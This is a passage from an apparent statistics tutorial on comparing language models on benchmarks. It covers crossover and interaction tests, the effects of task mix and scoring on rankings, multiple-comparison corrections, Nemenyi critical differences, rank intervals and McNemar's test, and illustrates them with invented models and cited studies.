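Gail and Simon published a test specifically for changes of sign, which they called crossovers, in 1985. They designed it for medical trials, where a treatment might help some patients and harm others. To compare two models, the analyst divides the gap in each family by its standard error and squares the result. The analyst then adds up the squares separately for the families where the first model leads and for those where the second leads. The test statistic is the smaller sum. With two families, it must exceed 2.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so each model must lead one family by at least 1.645 standard errors.

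In the invented benchmark, Ash leads Birch by 1.0 point on 300 coding questions, and Birch leads Ash by 6.3 points on 300 factual questions. If the question-by-question difference has a variance of 1/9, as in Miller's example, the standard error of each gap is 1.9 points. Dividing each gap by its standard error and squaring the result gives 0.27 for coding and 10.8 for factual recall. The smaller value is far below 2.71, so the crossover is not significant.

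Unlike the crossover test, an ordinary interaction test on the same numbers gives a significant result, with a p-value of about 0.007. The two gaps differ by 7.3 points, with a standard error of 2.7. This is good evidence that Birch's advantage over Ash depends on the family, but not that Ash is truly better at coding. Ash would have needed a coding lead of about 3.2 points to pass the crossover test.

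Held's *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* describes an R function that needs only the gap and its standard error in each subgroup. SAS's *Gail-Simon Test for Qualitative Interactions* uses the difference between two proportions in each subgroup, which suits separate groups of patients. Two models usually answer the same questions, so it is probably better to supply a standard error that accounts for the pairing.

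Piantadosi and Gail (1993), in *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions*, proposed an alternative that uses only the strongest lead in each direction, and found it more powerful in some situations. Each test compares one pair of models at a time. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so an analyst who tests them all must correct for the number of comparisons.

### Subjects and prompts on MMLU

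The choice of unit also matters when testing for order changes. In Neuhof and Benjamini's MMLU study, the models separated clearly when the units were prompt wordings but overlapped when the units were subjects. This indicates that the gaps between models vary much more across subjects than across wordings.

But some of that variation comes from the questions. Each subject has its own 100 questions, so the measured gap between two models would vary between subjects even if the true gap didn't. With Miller's variance of 1/9, the draw of questions alone would make the gap in a subject vary by about 3.3 points. The wordings, by contrast, were all tried on the same questions.

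Within a single subject, Neuhof and Benjamini had 100 questions and 100 wordings, and the gaps between models varied more across questions than across wordings. Sample size can't explain this difference, since the two numbers were equal. The result suggests that adding subjects and questions is more useful than adding prompts for getting a ranking that holds more widely.

Some subjects also separate the models better than others. On clinical knowledge, the models fell into several distinct groups, while on virology they were almost impossible to tell apart. Neuhof and Benjamini classed a subject as uninformative if at least 14 of the 15 models could be in the top three, which was true of 27 of the 57 subjects. If the models' observed order differed between two such subjects, that would be weak evidence that their true order differed. The contrast between virology and clinical knowledge doesn't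 show a reversal either, since the gaps between models may just be smaller in virology.

The clear separation with wordings as the units also came partly from small gaps between models. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted only gaps of more than two percentage points, the models' possible ranks overlapped whichever unit they used.

### Predicting a model's rank on a new task

A user with a new task may care less about a model's average rank than about where it will rank on that task. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, constructed an interval for the rank on a new task. They start with the range of ranks that each model could truly hold on each existing task. For each model, they then sort the lower ends of these ranges across tasks, sort the upper ends separately, and cut off a share of the extremes.

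The MMLU example uses models' rank intervals on 47 subjects to predict their ranks on the other ten. For each model, the predicted range runs from the 12th-lowest of the 47 lower ends to the 36th-lowest of the 47 upper ends. If a new subject comes from the same distribution as the old ones, its lower end is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all 48. The chance that it falls below the 12th-lowest is therefore at most 12/48, or 25%, and the same applies at the upper end. The new subject's own rank interval can also be wrong, with a probability of up to 5%. Together these add up to a failure rate of at most 55%, so the guaranteed coverage is 45%.

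Actual coverage is usually higher than the guarantee. In simulations with the same cut-offs and no ties or correlations between models, the intervals contained the true rank on new tasks between 73% and 99% of the time, depending on the setting. A stronger guarantee requires more tasks, because with six tasks the method can guarantee at most about 66% coverage, even with the least possible trimming.

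Adding tasks doesn't narrow the interval, because the interval describes how much a model's rank varies between tasks, and that variation remains however many tasks the benchmark has. In one simulated setting with ten models, the average width was 46% of the full range with 20 tasks and 45% with 60. Adding data within each task narrowed the interval, from 84% with ten scores per model and task to 46% with 200.

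A wide interval does not necessarily mean that the order of models changes between tasks. Neuhof and Benjamini also analysed TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data. Two of the top models, CAT and REALMLP, had identical intervals for a new data set, but the precision of their ranks differed across the existing data sets. CAT's rank was uncertain on most of them, while REALMLP's was precise on some and uncertain on others. REALMLP's rank was also more precise than CAT's on regression tasks.

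The guarantee also depends on new tasks resembling the old ones. Intervals from 47 exam subjects provide little information about a model's rank on, for example, repairing software.

### How the mix of tasks shifts ranks

When the order differs between families, the overall ranking depends on how many questions come from each. In the invented benchmark, Birch scores higher overall when half the questions are about coding. If the scores within each family stayed the same, Ash would overtake Birch if coding made up more than 86% of the questions.

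*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examines this effect on real benchmarks. It introduces BenchHub, which combines 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions and uses a language model to label each question by subject, required skill and cultural context. Among 15 open-weight models, 31 of the 105 pairs (29.5%) changed order between the science questions and the art and sports questions.

This count includes reversals between models that are nearly equal, and some of those would happen by chance. Shuffling the subject labels among the questions would show how many reversals to expect if the order didn't really change. Labelling errors tend to lower the count, because mixing up questions from two categories makes the categories look more alike. The labelling model assigned the right subject about 87% of the time on validation data.

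The same study drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, 100 times each: at random, stratified by subject, and with the subject mixes of MixEval and Chatbot Arena, two popular ways to compare general-purpose models. On average, a model's accuracy on the English questions differed by 3.4 percentage points between its best and worst mixes. The team also compared each model's ranks under every pair of sampling methods. The distributions of ranks differed significantly in 48 of 90 comparisons (53.3%).

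The 3.4 points are more informative than the 53.3%, because with 10,000 draws per method instead of 100, even tiny shifts in rank would have become statistically significant.

The mix of questions can change which model ranks first for a particular use. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B led on a general mix, but Qwen3-30B-A3B moved ahead of it when the researchers selected English questions to match a legal chatbot that needs advanced reasoning. The effect of the mix can also be mistaken for another cause of a change in order. More than half of the English MMLU questions concern the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of those in its Korean counterpart, KMMLU, concern science and technology. A model that ranks higher on KMMLU than on MMLU may therefore be better at science rather than at Korean.

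### Order changes that come from scoring

Changes in model order between task families may not reflect differences in ability, mainly because the families often differ in scoring as well as content. An evaluator might score coding tasks by running the code, and factual tasks by searching the answer for a matching name. A model that gives correct answers in unusual wording would then drop in the factual ranking.

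In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence for this objection in cybersecurity. They audited eight benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two of the benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, have near-identical tasks on rating the severity of software vulnerabilities and on identifying the group behind an attack. If the order of models depended only on the skill involved, the rankings on these matching tasks should have been similar. Yet Kendall's tau between the rankings was only 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution. Without ties, about 16 or 17 of the 45 pairs of models would be in opposite orders.

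Berriche and colleagues trace the disagreement largely to scoring conventions. On attribution, for example, one version of CTI-Bench's scoring gives credit for a group's aliases and for related groups, while AthenaBench marks each answer right or wrong. On severity, AthenaBench excludes answers that its software can't read. When the team counted these answers as maximally wrong, the scores of the nine affected models fell by a median of 55.9 points.

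The scoring method can reverse the order of two models on the same questions. On RedSage-Bench, another benchmark in the audit, Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when software extracted the chosen option from each written answer. When the evaluators instead compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the options, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% and Qwen3.6 scored 59.2%.

Berriche and colleagues then standardized the prompts, settings and scoring wherever the tasks allowed it. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. These moves were not due to the draw of questions, since every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of 5,000 resamples of the questions. A test for order changes would probably have found many of these differences significant, because it can rule out chance as the cause but not a difference in scoring.

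If the raw answers are available, evaluators can rescore them under another reasonable rule and check whether the order of models still changes between task families. Rescoring can test the effect of differences in how software reads and grades answers. Testing differences in prompts or length limits requires new runs, because these affect the answers themselves.

Scoring is unlikely to explain every change in order. *TRL-BENCH* (Pang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models that convert tables of data into numerical representations. It fed every model's representations into the same kinds of simple prediction and search tools, yet the leading model still depended on the task. General text models often led when much of the information was in the table's wording, while specialized models led on tasks that resembled their training. The 20 models were trained in very different ways, so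 their strengths may differ more than those of general-purpose chatbots.

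## Finding which pairs of models differ

Comparing models two at a time after a significant overall test can require many tests, because k models form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Four models have 6 pairs and fifteen have 105. At the 5% level, each test of two equally good models has a 5% chance of a false finding. If all fifteen models were equally good, testing every pair would produce about five significant differences on average.

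### Family-wise error, Bonferroni and Holm

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false finding in a set of related tests, called a family. For six independent tests of equally good models, it is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Pairwise tests are not independent, because one model's lucky score affects all of its comparisons. In a simulation of four models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found a rate of about 19%, nearly four times the intended 5%.

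The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. As *Etymologia* (2015) explains, the risk of at least one false positive is up to 25% for five tests at the 5% level, and at most 5% for five tests at the 1% level. These limits hold even if the tests are dependent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances.

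Holm's correction gives the same protection but finds more differences. For m tests, the analyst follows these steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m.
3. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05/(m − 1), then the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that fails, and treat that pair and all later pairs as not significant.

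The thresholds can rise without pushing the chance of any false finding above 5%. Suppose t of the null hypotheses are true. A false finding can first occur when the procedure reaches the first of these. At least t hypotheses then remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/t. By Bonferroni's argument, the chance that any of the t true hypotheses has a p-value that low is at most 5%.

*An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) compares five learning algorithms on 30 data sets. The table shows the paper's p-values for the ten pairs, with the thresholds for three kinds of correction.

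| Pair | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5, Kernel | <0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Naive Bayes, Kernel | <0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| Kernel, CN2 | 0.0029 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| C4.5, 1-NN | 0.0048 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 1-NN, Kernel | 0.0080 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 1-NN, Naive Bayes | 0.0101 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| C4.5, CN2 | 0.0128 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
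| Naive Bayes, CN2 | 0.0247 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 1-NN, CN2 | 0.744 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| C4.5, Naive Bayes | 0.807 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni's correction finds four differences and Holm's finds five. Holm's procedure stops at the sixth pair, where 0.0101 just exceeds 0.0100.

More powerful procedures use the logical links between pairs. If C4.5 and Kernel differ, CN2 can't be equal to both. If one of the ten null hypotheses is false, at most six others can be true, so Shaffer's procedure uses 0.05/6 instead of 0.05/9 at the second step. It finds six differences in this example. The Bergmann-Hommel procedure checks every logically possible combination and finds eight, but the number of combinations grows so fast that the procedure is impractical when there are many models.

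Software often reports adjusted p-values, which the analyst can compare with 0.05. Holm's correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests remaining at that step, or uses the previous adjusted value if that is larger. Different p-values can therefore have the same adjusted value. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, tests all 36 pairs of nine models on MMLU. Three pairs of neighbours in the ranking do not differ significantly, and all three have an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

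### Controlling the false discovery rate

An analyst who can tolerate a few false findings may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant findings that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure compares the i-th smallest p-value with i × 0.05/m. The largest p-value at or below its threshold is significant, and so are all smaller ones. In the table, that is the eighth (0.0247 against 0.040), so eight pairs differ significantly.

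*APEX-Accounting* (2026) applies this procedure to nine models and finds that 34 of the 36 pairs differ. The exceptions are two pairs of neighbours in the ranking: Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.2 points apart, and GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5, 1.9 points apart. At a false discovery rate of 5%, one or two of the 34 findings would be false, probably among those that only just passed. Three gaps passed narrowly, all between neighbours, including Claude Fable 5's lead of 3.8 points over Muse Spark 1.1. Readers often care most about neighbours, so an overall rate of 5% may give them too much confidence in those gaps.

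Demšar considers controlling the false discovery rate less suitable for comparing algorithms because the researcher has to choose an acceptable rate. This objection seems weak, since the 5% level used to control the family-wise error rate is also a choice.

### Which tests to count, and whether to correct

Kotawala chooses the family of comparisons, either all pairs or only neighbours in the ranking, before looking at any p-values. Srivastava and colleagues compared eight systems and corrected for all 28 pairs, although the table in their appendix shows only the seven comparisons with the base model. If they had corrected only for a shortlist, the number of tests would have depended on which systems did best. They acknowledge that correcting for all pairs is more conservative than a pre-planned comparison of finalists with the base model.

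The main drawback of correction is that it misses more real differences. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, requires about 2.11 times as many questions. Among ten pairs whose scores differ by two to five points, the benchmark has too few questions to resolve four pairs without the correction and six with it. Holm's correction never needs more questions than Bonferroni's.

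Some researchers therefore oppose routine correction. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* cites Sander Greenland's argument that unthinking correction can lead to misleading and even dangerous conclusions. For example, it is better for an airport metal detector to raise false alarms than to miss a weapon. An evaluator checking whether a new model is less safe than its predecessor might reasonably prefer false alarms too.

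Another objection, which *Efficacy of metacognitive training on symptom severity, neurocognition and social cognition* attributes to Perneger, is that the meaning of a result depends on how many other tests the researchers ran. Adding a tenth model to a leaderboard of nine raises the number of pairs from 36 to 45 and lowers Bonferroni's threshold from 0.0014 to 0.0011. A gap between two models could then stop being significant even though neither score had changed.

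The best argument for correcting the p-values is that readers of a leaderboard don't choose a pair in advance. They look over all the pairs and notice the largest gaps, and the largest of 36 chance gaps is usually much larger than a typical one. Someone who decided beforehand to compare two particular models can reasonably use the uncorrected p-value. Publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values would serve both kinds of reader.

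Statisticians disagree about when to correct for multiple comparisons. According to the COVID-19 study, some recommend correction for exploratory work, while Bender and Lange recommend it only for well-targeted hypotheses, because exploratory tests may not form a clear family. This is less of a problem for a leaderboard, where the family is all the pairs of models.

### The Nemenyi critical difference

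The Nemenyi test is the traditional post-hoc test after a Friedman test. It declares two models different if their average ranks differ by at least the critical difference,

CD = q × √( k(k + 1) / (6N) ),

where k is the number of models and N the number of tasks. The square root is the standard error of the difference between two average ranks if every order of the models is equally likely. The value of q comes from the distribution of the largest gap among k equal models, so the correction for multiple comparisons is built in. At the 5% level, q is 1.960 for two models, 2.569 for four and 3.164 for ten.

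In Demšar's example of four versions of C4.5 on 14 data sets, the critical difference is 2.569 × 0.488, or 1.25. The largest gap in average rank, between the version with fixed settings (3.143) and the one with both settings tuned (1.964), is 1.18. So although the overall test is significant, the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between any two versions. Adjusting for ties lowers the critical difference to 1.19, which is still larger than that gap.

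These results are consistent because the overall test combines evidence from all four versions, two with good ranks and two with poor ones, while the post-hoc test needs strong evidence about a single pair. Demšar concludes only that some of the versions differ. This combination of results came up in only a few of a thousand experiments.

Planning fewer comparisons can make differences easier to detect. Suppose the researcher had planned only to test whether tuning improves on fixed settings, which takes three comparisons instead of six. The p-values are 0.016 for tuning both settings, 0.019 for tuning m, and 0.607 for tuning cf. Holm's thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so tuning m helps, whether or not cf is also tuned. This test is valid only if the researcher chose the question before seeing the results.

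### What a bar in the diagram means

Demšar also introduced the critical difference diagram, which places the models along a line by average rank. A horizontal bar joins each group of models whose average ranks are too close for the test to separate, and another line above shows the critical difference.

In the invented benchmark, with four models and six tasks, the critical difference is 1.91. Birch (average rank 1.58) and Elm (4.00) differ significantly. One bar joins Birch, Ash and Cedar, and another joins Ash, Cedar and Elm. Ash and Elm share a bar even though Ash scored 4 to 18 points higher on all six tasks. The bar means only that the test could not separate them with six tasks.

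Overlapping bars are another reason a bar can't mean equality. If Birch equalled Ash and Ash equalled Elm, Birch would equal Elm, but the test found that Birch and Elm differ. Demšar's example has the same pattern at the 10% level, where the critical difference is 1.12. Fixed settings are significantly worse than tuning m or tuning both parameters, but tuning only cf shares one bar with fixed settings and another with the other two versions. Demšar says the data are insufficient to place the cf version in either group, and rejects the conclusion that it belongs to both.

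### How other models can change the verdict

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, raise the more basic objection that the difference between two models' average ranks depends on how the other models perform. Adding or removing other models can therefore change whether the test finds a difference between A and B. Their first example has five algorithms and 20 data sets. The table gives each algorithm's accuracy, with its rank in brackets.

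| Algorithm | First ten data sets | Last ten data sets | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 (5) | 80 (3) | 4.0 |
| B | 80 (1) | 50 (4) | 2.5 |
| C | 55 (4) | 45 (5) | 4.5 |
| D | 60 (3) | 85 (2) | 2.5 |
| E | 65 (2) | 90 (1) | 1.5 |

A and B each win ten times, always by 30 points, and both have an average accuracy of 65. A direct test of the two gives a p-value of 1. But when B wins, the other three algorithms fall between them, so B ranks four places above A. When A wins, B ranks directly below it. Their average ranks therefore differ by 1.5, which exceeds the threshold of about 1.4, so the rank-based test finds a difference between A and B.

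Researchers could produce this effect without intending to. Suppose a company enters a model and four weaker variants that always rank just behind it, and the main model and a rival each rank first on 10 of 20 tasks. The main model then has an average rank of 1.5 and the rival 3.5. This gap of 2 exceeds the critical difference for six models, which is 1.69, so the main model would count as better under the test.

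Including other models in the comparison can also make a real difference harder to detect. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, algorithm B's scores are on average 1.5 standard deviations higher than algorithm A's on 20 data sets, while algorithms C, D and E are far better than both. The sign test, which only counts how often each algorithm wins, detects the difference between A and B with a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.046 for the test based on average ranks.

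This is because A and B nearly always take the last two places, so their average ranks can hardly differ by more than 1. The standard error formula assumes that all five algorithms are ranked in random order, so its result is √5 times too large. Even without correction, B has to win on all 20 data sets to reach the threshold of 0.98. Both probabilities are for a single uncorrected comparison. With a Bonferroni correction for all ten pairs, the sign test's power would fall to about 0.67, and the average-rank test would have almost no chance of finding the difference.

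The problem also occurs with real algorithms. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers, including naive Bayes and a variant called hidden naive Bayes, on 54 data sets. Ten of the possible pools of four classifiers contain both. The two differed significantly in seven of these pools but not in the other three, although neither one's scores changed from pool to pool.

García and Herrera also advise against the Nemenyi test, in their case because it misses too many differences. They replace its threshold with Holm's or Shaffer's but still use average ranks, so the same objection applies to their procedures.

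Average ranks show how models place within a particular pool. In the example with 20 data sets, B does place higher than A on average in that pool, but it would be wrong to conclude that B beats A, because a direct comparison contradicts this.

### Wilcoxon and sign tests over tasks

Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of models using only that pair's scores, with either a sign test or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and then correcting for the number of pairs. For the Wilcoxon test, the analyst takes the difference between the two models' scores on each task and ranks these differences by size, ignoring their signs. The test compares the sum of the ranks for the tasks one model won with the sum for the tasks the other won. This test gives a p-value of 0.0002 for naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, regardless of which other models are in the pool.

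Demšar works through the Wilcoxon test for C4.5 with fixed settings against C4.5 with m tuned. The tuned version does better on ten data sets, worse on two and the same on two, and the rank sums are 93 and 12. Flipping the signs of the 12 non-zero differences in all 4,096 possible ways gives an exact p-value of 0.0078. This is just below 0.0083, Holm's first threshold for six pairs, so the Wilcoxon test finds a difference that the Nemenyi test did not. But the usual normal approximation gives 0.011, which is above the threshold.

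The sign test ignores the size of the differences and has less power than the Wilcoxon test. Demšar splits the two ties evenly and treats the resulting 11 wins out of 14 as significant, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057. The Wilcoxon test's extra power depends on the assumption that the differences are distributed symmetrically. A model that wins many tasks by a little and loses a few by a lot would violate this assumption, and the sign test would be safer.

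Unlike average ranks, separate tests for each pair can also produce a cycle in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the results don't always put the models in a single order.

The remedy doesn't completely remove the influence of the pool either, because the correction still depends on the number of models. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) argues that even diagrams based on corrected Wilcoxon tests are unstable and open to manipulation. It proposes a matrix of pairwise comparisons that stay the same when other methods are added or removed. But this means the matrix can't correct for the number of models, so readers have to allow for multiple comparisons themselves. A threshold that tightens with each new model seems a much less serious problem than a difference in ranks that other models can create.

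### How many tasks a comparison needs

The remedy's largest drawback is that it cannot find any significant pair when there are too few tasks. The lowest possible exact two-sided p-value for either test is 2/2ᴺ, which occurs when one model beats the other on all N tasks. No pair can be significant unless this minimum is at or below Holm's first threshold.

| Models | Pairs | Holm's first threshold | Fewest tasks |
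|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.0083 | 8 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.0024 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 15 | 105 | 0.0005 | 13 |

Even with these numbers of tasks, one model has to beat another on every task to pass the first threshold. The invented benchmark has only six tasks, so Holm-corrected Wilcoxon tests could not find a difference even between Birch and Elm, although the Nemenyi test did.

The Nemenyi test can find differences with fewer tasks, but only very large ones. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, compared seven methods of explaining a model's predictions in words, using six data sets. The critical difference was about 3.7 ranks, out of a largest possible gap of 6. The Friedman test was significant for 11 of their 12 measures of text quality, yet the Nemenyi test never separated more than 5 of the 21 pairs.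 On a measure of cause-and-effect language, it separated none, even though the Friedman test's p-value was below 0.001.

Cedro and Martens found no significant differences among the three strongest methods and suggest that such methods converge on comparable scores. The test provides little support for this, because two methods had to differ by 3.7 in average rank for the difference to be significant. Methods that take the top three places on every data set can differ by at most 2, even if they always finish in the same order.

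### Turning pairwise tests into rank intervals

A list of 105 pairwise results is hard to read. A rank interval summarizes the results for each model as the range of ranks it could truly hold. To find a model's interval, Neuhof and Benjamini run one-sided tests of whether each other model is better, with Holm's correction at the 2.5% level. The model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better. They then test in the same way whether each other model is worse. The worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

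Suppose each gap between average scores in the invented benchmark has a standard error of 1.5 points. Cedar (72.5) trails Birch (76.2) by 3.7 points, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.007. This is below Holm's first threshold for Cedar's three comparisons, 0.025/3 or 0.0083, so Birch is significantly better. Ash leads Cedar by only one point, which is not significant, so Cedar's best possible rank is 2. Only Elm is significantly worse than Cedar, so Cedar's worst possible rank is 3. By the same method, Birch's rank interval runs from 1 to 2, Ash's runs from 1 to 3, and Elm can only be fourth.

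The 95% guarantee for each of these intervals holds only for a model chosen in advance. The chance that at least one of the four is wrong may be higher than 5%. Neuhof and Benjamini caution that such intervals are not sufficient for models selected after the ranking, which would include whichever model comes first.

A guarantee that covers all the models at once requires a correction that includes every pair. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software for both kinds of interval. One of its methods applies Holm's correction to every pair in both directions, which gives 12 one-sided tests at the 5% level for the invented benchmark. The p-values for the three comparisons with Elm are well below their thresholds, and the next threshold is 0.05/9, or 0.0056. The p-value of 0.007 for Birch and Cedar is above that, so their difference is no longer significant and their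 intervals widen to 1 to 3, the same as Ash's.

Holm's correction works for any dependence between the tests, but it can be stricter than necessary when the models' scores are correlated. The main method of Chetverikov and colleagues accounts for these correlations. It simulates many sets of errors from the estimated variances and correlations, records the largest standardized gap in each set, and uses the 95th percentile of these gaps as the threshold. This usually gives narrower intervals, but it requires enough data for the scores to be roughly normal.

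The same software can list every model that might belong in the top few. A top-three list, for example, includes each model whose best possible rank is third or better. It always has at least three models and usually more.

Neuhof and Benjamini applied their intervals for individual models to 45 chatbots from 2024 and 2025, using votes from Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval included only first place. The models in second to seventh place all had intervals starting at 2 and ending at 7 or 8, and Kimi K2, in 11th place, had an interval from 9 to 20.

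## Why overlapping confidence intervals do not settle a comparison

Charts of benchmark results seldom include rank intervals or pairwise tests. Those that show any uncertainty usually give each model its own error bar, and readers check whether the bars overlap. If two models' 95% single-model intervals don't overlap, the models usually differ significantly, but if the intervals do overlap, the difference may or may not be significant. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for ecologists, lists as false the belief that overlap rules out a significant difference. According to Statistics Done Wrong's *When differences in significance aren’t significant differences*, most of the psychologists, neuroscientists and medical researchers in one survey misjudged significance from error bars.

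### How far apart two intervals have to be

Suppose models A and B have standard errors SE_A and SE_B. Each 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so the two intervals separate only when

gap > 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B).

A test of the difference uses the standard error of the gap itself. If the models answered independent sets of questions, their variances add up, and the gap is significant when

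gap > 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

The gap needed for a significant difference is always smaller than the gap needed to separate the intervals. The first is proportional to √(SE_A² + SE_B²) and the second to SE_A + SE_B, whose square is larger by 2 × SE_A × SE_B. With equal standard errors, the difference is significant once the gap reaches 2.77 standard errors, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 3.92.

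Intervals that just touch therefore give a p-value of about 0.006, not 0.05. For independent means, *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives the rule of thumb that the p-value reaches 0.05 when the intervals overlap by about half the length of one arm. When one standard error is much larger than the other, touching intervals give a p-value closer to 0.05. If it is ten times as large, the p-value is about 0.03.

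*XREPOTEST* (2026), which compares 14 models on writing unit tests, counts a top model as distinguishable from the runner-up if their 95% intervals don't overlap. This cautious rule will miss some real differences, but the paper also runs paired tests.

Models on a leaderboard usually answer the same questions, which changes the standard error of the gap again. Miller gives the formula

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

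where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. It is usually positive, because models tend to find the same questions hard. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning on 100 shared questions, and its paired standard errors are between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones. Among 40 pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Kotawala found that an unpaired analysis would need a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

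Two models' scores could be negatively correlated if each model were good at the questions the other got wrong. The standard error of the gap would then be larger than for independent models. But even at r = −1, it is only SE_A + SE_B, the sum in the first threshold. Separated intervals therefore imply a significant difference whatever the correlation, as long as the standard errors are right and the analyst makes only one comparison.

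The overlap rule can miss most of the differences that paired tests detect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* compares six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Its scores and standard errors imply separate confidence intervals for only one of the 15 pairs, the first and last models (29.1% and 23.8%). Paired tests find five significant differences, three of which remain significant after Holm's correction.

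### McNemar's test and the discordant items

Two more invented models, Fir and Hazel, answer the same 1,000 questions. Fir gets 82% right and Hazel 79%. Fir's interval runs from 79.6 to 84.4 and Hazel's from 76.5 to 81.5, so they overlap. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be 1.77 points and the p-value 0.09.

McNemar's test makes use of the shared questions. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better, so the test looks only at the discordant items, which exactly one model answers correctly. If the models are equally good, each discordant item is equally likely to favour either of them. Let b be the number that only Fir gets right and c the number that only Hazel gets right. The statistic is

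χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

which the analyst compares with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The paired interval for the gap uses the same two counts. With n questions, its standard error is

SE = √( (b + c) − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

Fir's lead of 30 questions means that b − c = 30, but b + c, the number of discordant items, can vary. The table shows four possible values, including the smallest and largest that these scores allow.

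| Only Fir right | Only Hazel right | SE of the gap (points) | 95% interval for the gap | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.9 to 4.1 | 30.0 | <0.0001 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.94 | 1.15 to 4.85 | 10.0 | 0.0016 |
| 150 | 120 | 1.64 | −0.2 to 6.2 | 3.33 | 0.07 |
| 210 | 180 | 1.97 | −0.9 to 6.9 | 2.31 | 0.13 |

Each model's score and single-model interval are the same in every row. A reader with only the published scores can't tell which row is the real one, and therefore can't tell whether Fir's lead is significant.

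Whether a difference is significant also depends on the number of comparisons. With 60 and 30 discordant items, the p-value of 0.0016 is below Holm's first threshold for the 10 pairs among five models (0.005), but above the one for the 45 pairs among ten models (0.0011). Separated intervals have the same problem. GraphPad, which makes statistics software, points out that the rule about non-overlapping intervals does not apply to multiple comparisons, because analysts usually calculate each interval without regard to the others. For two independent models with equal standard errors, intervals that just touch give a p-value of 0.0056, which is above Holm's first threshold for five models.

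The chi-squared distribution is an approximation. An exact version of McNemar's test treats the discordant items as tosses of a fair coin. In 90 tosses, the probability of a split of 60 to 30 or more extreme is 0.0021. The library *evalci* uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 discordant items and a slightly corrected chi-squared otherwise.

The choice of version can determine whether a borderline difference counts as statistically significant. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, and Kotawala reports a p-value of 0.049 from the chi-squared version and 0.054 from the exact one. An analyst should choose the version in advance, and a reader should treat both results as about equally strong evidence.

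### Gemini and Grok on 546 medical narratives

*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (Ali, Ahmed and Azim, 2026) compared 19 models on matching patients' descriptions of their symptoms to one of five medical specialties. All the models classified the same 546 descriptions. Gemini 3.6 Flash was right on 90.3% of them (interval 87.5% to 92.5%) and Grok 4.5 on 88.3% (interval 85.3% to 90.7%).

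The team ran McNemar's test on four pairs of models and applied Holm's correction. The other models in these pairs were a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier; Bi-LSTM, a recurrent neural network; and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model that the team fine-tuned for the task.

| Pair | Accuracy | Only the first right / only the second right | p-value | After Holm's correction |
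|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Bi-LSTM | 85.0, 79.7 | 51 / 22 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Gemini, Grok | 90.3, 88.3 | 17 / 6 | 0.035 | 0.104 |
| Grok, XLM-RoBERTa | 88.3, 86.3 | 39 / 28 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, SVM | 86.3, 85.0 | 38 / 31 | 0.470 | 0.470 |

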